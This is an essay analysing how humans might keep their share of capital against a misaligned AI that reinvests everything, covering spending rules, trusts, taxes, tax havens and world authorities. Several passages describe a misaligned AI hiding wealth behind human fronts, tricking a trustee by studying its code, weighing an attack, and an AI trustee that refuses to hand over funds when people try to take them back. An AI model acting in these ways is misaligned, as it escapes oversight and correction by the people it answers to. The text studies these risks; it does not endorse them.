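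The Bank had the most influence before the pipeline existed. Once the oil was flowing, Chad could manage without the Bank, and few Chadians had received anything from the fund that gave them a reason to defend it. Chad was also so poor that some of its people had a much stronger claim to the money than a later, richer generation would, although the government wanted to spend more of it on security.

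Norway's spending rule might fail against a misaligned AI even if Norway followed it perfectly. The rule is meant to match spending to the fund's expected return, and Norway lowered the figure to 3% of the fund when it expected to earn less. If AI capital earned 30% a year in a fully automated economy, the same reasoning would raise spending to 30%. Norway would then reinvest nothing, whereas it would reinvest 90% of its returns if it kept spending at 3%. If humans followed this rule and reinvested nothing, an AI that started with 1% of all capital would catch up with them in about 15 years.

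### What a leaky fund costs

A fund can survive for a long time and still fall behind a rival. Suppose humans put all their wealth into a fund that reinvests everything, but once every 20 years, on average, somebody gets hold of half of it and spends it. This takes about 3.5 percentage points off the fund's yearly growth (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 20). At a 30% return, a misaligned AI that started with 1% of all wealth would typically catch up after 133 years.

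Luck matters a lot over a shorter period. If the raids come at random and average five per century, a given century could easily have two or eight. The table shows the human share after 100 years if the AI reinvests everything.

| Raids in 100 years | Chance | Human share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 12% | 96% or more |
| 3 or 4 | 32% | 86% to 93% |
| 5 or 6 | 32% | 61% to 76% |
| 7 or more | 24% | 44% or less |

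Several funds would be safer than one. If a single fund has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, it will probably be gone within a century. If humans divide the same wealth among ten funds that run the same risk independently, three or four will typically survive, and humans will still hold about 97% of all capital. Dividing the wealth doesn't help if a single law or rebellion can empty all ten funds.

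### Trusts and AI trustees

Since heirs won't be able to earn back a wasted fortune after full automation, Trammell and Patel predict more investment in "commitment technology". Families can already set up complicated trusts that keep their descendants from spending inherited wealth quickly, and this has become somewhat easier. Trammell and Patel also think an AI may be much easier to bind to a policy than a person is. They advise anyone who reaches the top to "tie your hands and the hands of your inheritors".

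An AI trustee could fix several weaknesses in earlier arrangements. Human trustees retire, and heirs can flatter them or offer them a share of the money. An AI could apply the same rule for centuries and gain nothing from giving in to heirs. Before putting it in charge, the founders could test copies of it on thousands of invented pleas from heirs to see which ones worked. It could also stay with the money when people changed jobs or fund managers, so that they couldn't use the change to cash out.

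But if the trustee obeys the law, it will hand over the money when parliament changes the law, as Chad's parliament did. If it refuses, people will have built an AI that controls an enormous amount of capital and resists attempts to take it away. From outside, it would be hard to tell apart from the misaligned AI it was meant to compete with. And if its aims turned out to be slightly wrong, nobody could correct them, and much of the human side's capital would in effect be controlled by a misaligned AI. I think this is a strong reason to accept a trustee that people can overrule, even though some of them will do so for bad reasons.

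### Reopening the fund for good reasons

If nobody can open a fund early, it stays closed even when people have excellent reasons to open it. They might need to pay for vaccines in a pandemic, or discover that the trustee was investing badly. The rival might also collapse, which would remove the need to wait.

The Philippine bank allowed for some of them by releasing the money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. After six months, no client had asked for early release. A fund for humanity could have similar exceptions, but its owners would themselves decide what counted as an emergency.

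Exceptions could be ruinous in total even if each one is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a person can make a series of decisions that badly serves the concerns they have all along. If the fund's owners approve one good cause a month, and each takes 1% of the money, the fund loses 12 percentage points of growth a year, and the misaligned AI catches up in 38 years. No single grant would noticeably change the outcome.

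A notice period is a better compromise than an absolute lock. It lets people change their minds for lasting reasons, while removing the temptation to spend on whatever seems urgent this year. In a pandemic the money would arrive too late to help, so people would also need a small reserve they could reach immediately. Someone might still lend against the fund during the notice period, unless the law made such loans impossible to collect.

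The founders also have to decide when the waiting ends. As long as capital earns 30% a year, waiting always makes the fund bigger, so a trustee told to pay out when waiting stops being profitable might never do so. A fixed date avoids this, but if it comes too early, the rival will still be growing when humans start to spend. A more sensible date is when growth reaches its physical limits, which at 30% a year could take about a century. The lock might therefore have to hold for 100 years, twice as long as Alaska's has so far, but not forever.

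### Would a rival change its plans?

A commitment that restrains people's own successors can work without anyone else knowing of it. If humans reinvest everything, they keep their share of capital whether or not the misaligned AI believes they will. The AI's beliefs matter only if they would change what it does.

A convincing human promise to wait gives little reason to slow down to a misaligned AI that is itself waiting to make paperclips. Whether humans waste their wealth or save all of it, the AI gets more in the end by reinvesting everything. The same is true of an AI that wants growth for its own sake.

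Whether the AI believes humans will keep their commitment could matter if they offered it a deal. Suppose they offer it 10% of all resources, permanently, if it stops competing, and that it wants as large a share as possible. If it turns the deal down and humans keep their commitment, it stays at its original 1%. If they slip and reinvest only 70% of their returns, it will have 98.8% after a century. The AI should accept only if it is at least 91% sure that humans will keep their commitment. If they offer it 2%, it would have to be 99% sure. An AI that could get most of what it wanted from a small share would accept while much less sure.

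Humans would struggle to convince a rival to that degree. The AI could read about the savings experiments and about Chad. It could examine the trust documents, and perhaps the trustee's code, but it would also have to believe that humans could never replace the trustee. Studying the code might also help it trick the trustee. Trammell and Patel, writing about taxing capital across borders, express a "tenuous" hope that AI will help countries to coordinate, partly by making threats of punishment believable even when carrying them out would be irrational. AI could similarly strengthen a human threat to seize the rival's factories if it grew past an agreed limit, as long as humans could find the factories.

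Being believed could also be dangerous. An AI that expects humans to squander their wealth can win by waiting peacefully, so it has little reason to risk an attack. If humans convince it that they will reinvest everything for a century, it can expect to end up with only 1% of total wealth by waiting, and an attack with a 5% chance of winning everything looks better. The AI would do better still by accepting an offer of 10%. Humans who advertised their commitment would be wise to make such an offer at the same time, and to be sure they could defend themselves if the AI turned it down.

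## Could humans keep their share without saving more?

People may find it hard to keep a promise to save for a century, and harder to convince a rival that they will. But while they own most of the world, they could also keep their share by slowing the rival down. Christiano suggested that a majority could tax savers or agree to crush a minority that competed without scruples. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai wrote that if copying a misaligned AI proved too hard, it would make more sense to prevent such AIs from arising. That might mean gaining enough of a lead to take over the world, or getting governments to coordinate.

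### How large the tax has to be

Suppose people reinvest 70% of their returns and the rival reinvests everything. If capital returns 30% a year, human wealth grows at 21% and the rival's at 30%. If a government takes 30% of the rival's returns, the rival can reinvest only the other 70%, so its wealth grows at 21% too. Humans then keep their 99% share for as long as the tax lasts and can go on consuming 30% of their returns.

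In general, the tax rate has to equal the fraction of returns that people consume. The rate would be 65% if people saved like the richest 1% of American families, and about 96% if they saved like the average American household.

These rates would hold the human share steady even if the government destroyed the revenue. If it instead gives the revenue to people and they reinvest 70% of it, a lower tax would also help maintain that share.

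| Tax on the rival's returns | Human share after 100 years if people get nothing | Human share after 100 years if people get the revenue | Where the decline stops if people get the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 19.7% | 37.3% | 26% |
| 20% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 58% |
| 30% | 99.0% | 99.1% | No decline |

The human share stops falling because tax revenue grows with the rival's wealth. Under a 20% tax, the rival's wealth grows at 24% a year. Once the human share falls to 58%, the revenue is large enough to raise the growth of human wealth from 21% to the same 24%. But by then people would depend on tax from a rival almost as rich as they are, and it might refuse to pay.

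In the interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that a government can choose separately what to tax and how to distribute the money. It could use the revenue to buy company stock and give it to people. If people kept all of it, a 20% tax would stop the decline in humans' share at 67%.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculated the best tax on an AI that owns all the capital, though they did so for a different purpose. In their model, people live on the tax revenue. A higher tax lets them consume more now but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar (θ = 1), the government should take a fraction of the AI's capital each year equal to people's discount rate, or about 4%, so a more patient society should take less. This rate doesn't depend on the AI's goals or how fast its capital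 grows.

A 4% tax would not protect the human share, because at a 30% return the rival would still grow by nearly 25% a year. If θ is 2, the same model gives a tax of 14%, which would slow the rival's growth to just under 12%. A government that considered only what people could consume might therefore tax too little to preserve their share, especially if it cared a lot about future generations. Such a low tax is reasonable in a model where the AI always pays, but a real AI that owned everything might stop paying.

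### Which taxes reach an owner who never spends?

Economists often favour a flat tax on consumption because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. But Trammell and Patel note that under full automation, capital would still become completely concentrated, even if the government shared out the revenue equally. An AI that was waiting to make paperclips would pay no tax until it started making them, while people would pay every year.

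A consumption tax could still help if the government used it to buy shares for people, but only by making them save more. Suppose people spend 30% of their returns, and a third of that spending is tax. If the government invests the tax, humans as a whole reinvest 80% of their returns instead of 70%, and the rival takes 77 years to catch up instead of 51.

Corporate taxes might also miss the rival. Korinek and Lockwood suggest adapting them to tax AI capital, since they already apply to owners that aren't human. But today's rules let companies deduct interest and the wear and tear on their machines. These deductions roughly exempt the ordinary return on an investment, so the tax falls mainly on extra profit, such as the profit from a monopoly. When a company borrows to invest, the deductions can even turn the tax into a subsidy.

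Trammell and Patel prefer a tax on capital itself, at rates that rise with wealth. An AI that owned 1% of the world's capital would be far richer than almost any person, so it would pay the top rate. They consider a progressive tax on consumption roughly equivalent, because people eventually spend whatever they invest. But if a government can't commit to keeping the consumption tax, the rich, and especially a patient AI, can put off spending until the rate falls.

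They especially like taxing large inheritances. People tend to care less about their heirs' consumption than about their own, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Such a tax would therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. But if humans were competing with an AI that never dies, only the humans would pay the tax.

Another of their proposals is a spending minimum for individuals, like the one US law already imposes on charitable foundations. If the state confiscates whatever an owner should have spent but didn't, nobody can pull ahead by saving more than the rule allows. To hold back the rival in the example, the minimum would have to be 30% of returns, or 9% of wealth a year. At the 5% required of foundations, the rival would still grow at 25% and would catch up after 115 years.

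The rule also depends on what counts as spending. Trammell and Patel expect some owners to spend on things close to investment, such as research. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips could comply by making some of them early, which would slow its growth. But a von Neumann probe, whose goal is to copy itself, could spend everything on copies and grow as fast as before.

Land is easier to tax, since its owner can't move it abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land. But nobody would want to own land if the tax were more than the income from it. Natural resources account for no more than about 5% of income today, so a tax on them couldn't take 30% of the rival's returns.

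### Britain's law against accumulating for too long

Parliament once limited saving because it feared that a private fortune could grow too large. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797 and left most of his fortune of about £600,000 in a trust. Under his will, the trustees had to keep reinvesting the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson living at his death had died. The courts upheld the will. According to the explanatory notes to the UK's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, people feared that unlimited accumulation could concentrate enough wealth to endanger the nation's economic independence or even the power of the Crown.

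In response, the Accumulations Act of 1800 limited the reinvestment of a trust's income to one of four periods, as the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) explains. People could choose their own lifetime, the 21 years after their death, or the childhood of certain heirs, which the Act defined in two ways. After the chosen period, the trustees had to pay the income to whoever would otherwise have been entitled to it.

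Thellusson's fortune turned out not to threaten anyone, because lawsuits and poor management had consumed most of its growth by the time his heirs received it in 1859.

A 21-year limit is much weaker when returns are high. At 5% a year, a fund nearly triples in that time, but at 30% it grows about 250-fold. The later version of the rule also exempted trusts set up by companies, and a misaligned AI might well hold its wealth through a company.

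Britain has since largely dropped the limit. The Scottish Law Commission suggested that the old fear of large landed estates no longer seemed valid, and it wanted Scottish law to suit modern finance. It quoted a report from Jersey, which was updating its trust law to compete with other jurisdictions for business. Trusts in England and Wales can now last 125 years and reinvest their income throughout, according to *New act gives flexibility*, by the law firm Birkett Long. At a 30% return, a trust could reach the physical limits of growth before the 125 years ended.

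### Capital that moves away

Competition between jurisdictions would be a bigger problem for a tax on the rival. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's capital refuses to impose the tax. Investors everywhere reinvest 70% of their returns, and they build all their new machines there. In a little over three years, that country would have as much capital as the rest of the world combined.

Trammell and Patel point out that a factory that needs no workers can go almost anywhere, including places without people or schools. New technology might also let owners put productive machines in international waters or in space, where no country could tax them.

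Countries can pressure tax havens today because havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This kind of threat works because banks need the American market. Under full automation, a haven wouldn't need a large population to have a large economy, so it could grow too large for other countries to pressure.

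*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) suggests that countries imposing sanctions would have the advantage at first. Davidson expects growth to speed up as an economy gets larger, so a large group of countries that trade with each other would grow faster than a small country on its own. No country can currently make everything it needs, and advanced chips alone depend on suppliers in many countries. He concludes that a country could outgrow the others only if it already produced more than half of the world's output. A new haven would produce far less than that, so the other countries could stop it if they cut it off early and all kept to the agreement.

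They would find this much harder if the haven were the leading AI country. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. To stay ahead, the United States would also have to keep others from copying its technology, and he thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader was less reassured by the half-of-output rule. The reader thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start in AI could outgrow the rest, unless they attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

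### A rival that hides, and humans who pay

Governments also have to find the rival's wealth before they can tax it. Suppose a misaligned AI holds half its wealth openly and half through companies that belong, on paper, to people. Even if a government confiscated the open half immediately, the hidden half would take 59 years to catch up with people who reinvest 70%, only eight years longer than the whole fortune would have taken. If the government missed a hundredth of the fortune, that hundredth would catch up in 102 years.

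A government wouldn't need to identify the rival if it taxed everyone's returns and divided the revenue equally among people. Humans as a whole would get back everything they paid, plus whatever the rival paid. If they kept reinvesting 70% of their income, their shares would match those in the table for a tax on the rival alone. A person acting as a front for the AI could collect only one person's payment. But wealth that inspectors never saw would still escape the tax.

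A general tax would also take the most from patient people, and the human side may depend on them. If they pay the tax and the rival evades it, the tax is worse than no tax. Suppose people who reinvest everything hold 5% of human wealth, and everyone else reinvests 35% of their returns. Without a tax, humans can keep about 83% of all capital. If the people who reinvest everything must pay a 30% tax on the returns from large fortunes, and the government spends the revenue, their wealth grows at 21% a year while the untaxed rival's grows at 30%. The rival then catches up with all of humanity in just over 26 years.

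Even if everyone pays, people are likely to save less when they keep less of the return, and after full automation that would slow the whole economy's growth.

A 30% tax would only freeze the human share wherever it stood, so timing matters too. Without the tax, the share held by people who reinvest 70% falls to 87% after 30 years, 73% after 40 and below half after 51. The later they act, the more wealth the rival has to spend on lobbyists, lawyers and, if necessary, weapons.

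### Who would hold the power to constrain?

Carlsmith calls constraining competition the classic answer when good values are at an inherent disadvantage. People could forbid anyone to create AIs with locust-like values, or stop such AIs from growing. This could require limits on settling space, building weapons, having offspring or developing technology.

Whoever enforced such limits would need great foresight and control, and would have to look for dangerous rivals inside their own organisation as well as outside it. Carlsmith worries about totalitarian control, but also about incompetence and stagnation. A world authority might keep newcomers out, as old guilds did, and people might stop experimenting and learning. He warns that people who ask for more control tend to picture the version they would like best, and may get a much worse one.

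A majority that holds down a minority also sets a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them unite and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology could stop this from going further. People might agree never to treat each other as they treated a misaligned AI, but a government with the power to stop an AI from growing could also use that power against human opponents.

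Despite these risks, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require substantial constraint, at least on locusts. He finds it plausible that a world of unrestrained competition would be very bad. People may need similar powers anyway to stop anyone from deliberately creating suffering or spreading instructions for catastrophic weapons. When a questioner proposed banning only the locusts' values, Carlsmith agreed that a narrow ban would make the problem easier, as long as people had first checked the other ways bad values could win.

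A ban on locusts wouldn't solve the problem of consumption, though, because an AI that wants paperclips isn't a locust but can still outgrow people just by saving. A tax on returns would slow both kinds of rival without requiring officials to judge anyone's values. The power to tax returns is also much milder than the power to ban growth, although someone would still have to inspect companies all over the world, and eventually in space.

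### Is it cheaper to wait?

The less people can save, the more of this danger is worth accepting. Suppose a world authority could keep the human share at 99% for a century but might seize everything. Suppose also that people would consider a seizure as bad as losing everything to the AI. People who reinvest 70% of their returns would have only 1.2% left after a century without the authority, so they would do better with it even if it were very likely to seize everything. People who reinvest 90% would have 83.1% without it, so they should accept it only if the chance of a seizure over the century is below 16%, or about one in 570 each year. People who keep to a fixed budget of 3% of their starting wealth would have 98.9% without it, so even a 0.2% chance of a seizure over the century would be too high.

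People who wait can still increase their spending every year. If they start by spending 3% of their wealth and raise their spending by 20% a year, they still keep 98.6% of all capital. With a 30% tax on the rival, they could start at 9% and raise their spending by 21% a year. The tax would therefore let them consume a little over three times as much during the first decade, which is a real benefit, though they would hardly be poor without it.

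People could also combine the two approaches. If they reinvested 90% of their returns, a tax of only 10% would keep the rival from catching up, and the rival would have less reason to hide or move its wealth. They would have more time to agree on the tax, since the rival would need 153 years to catch up without it.
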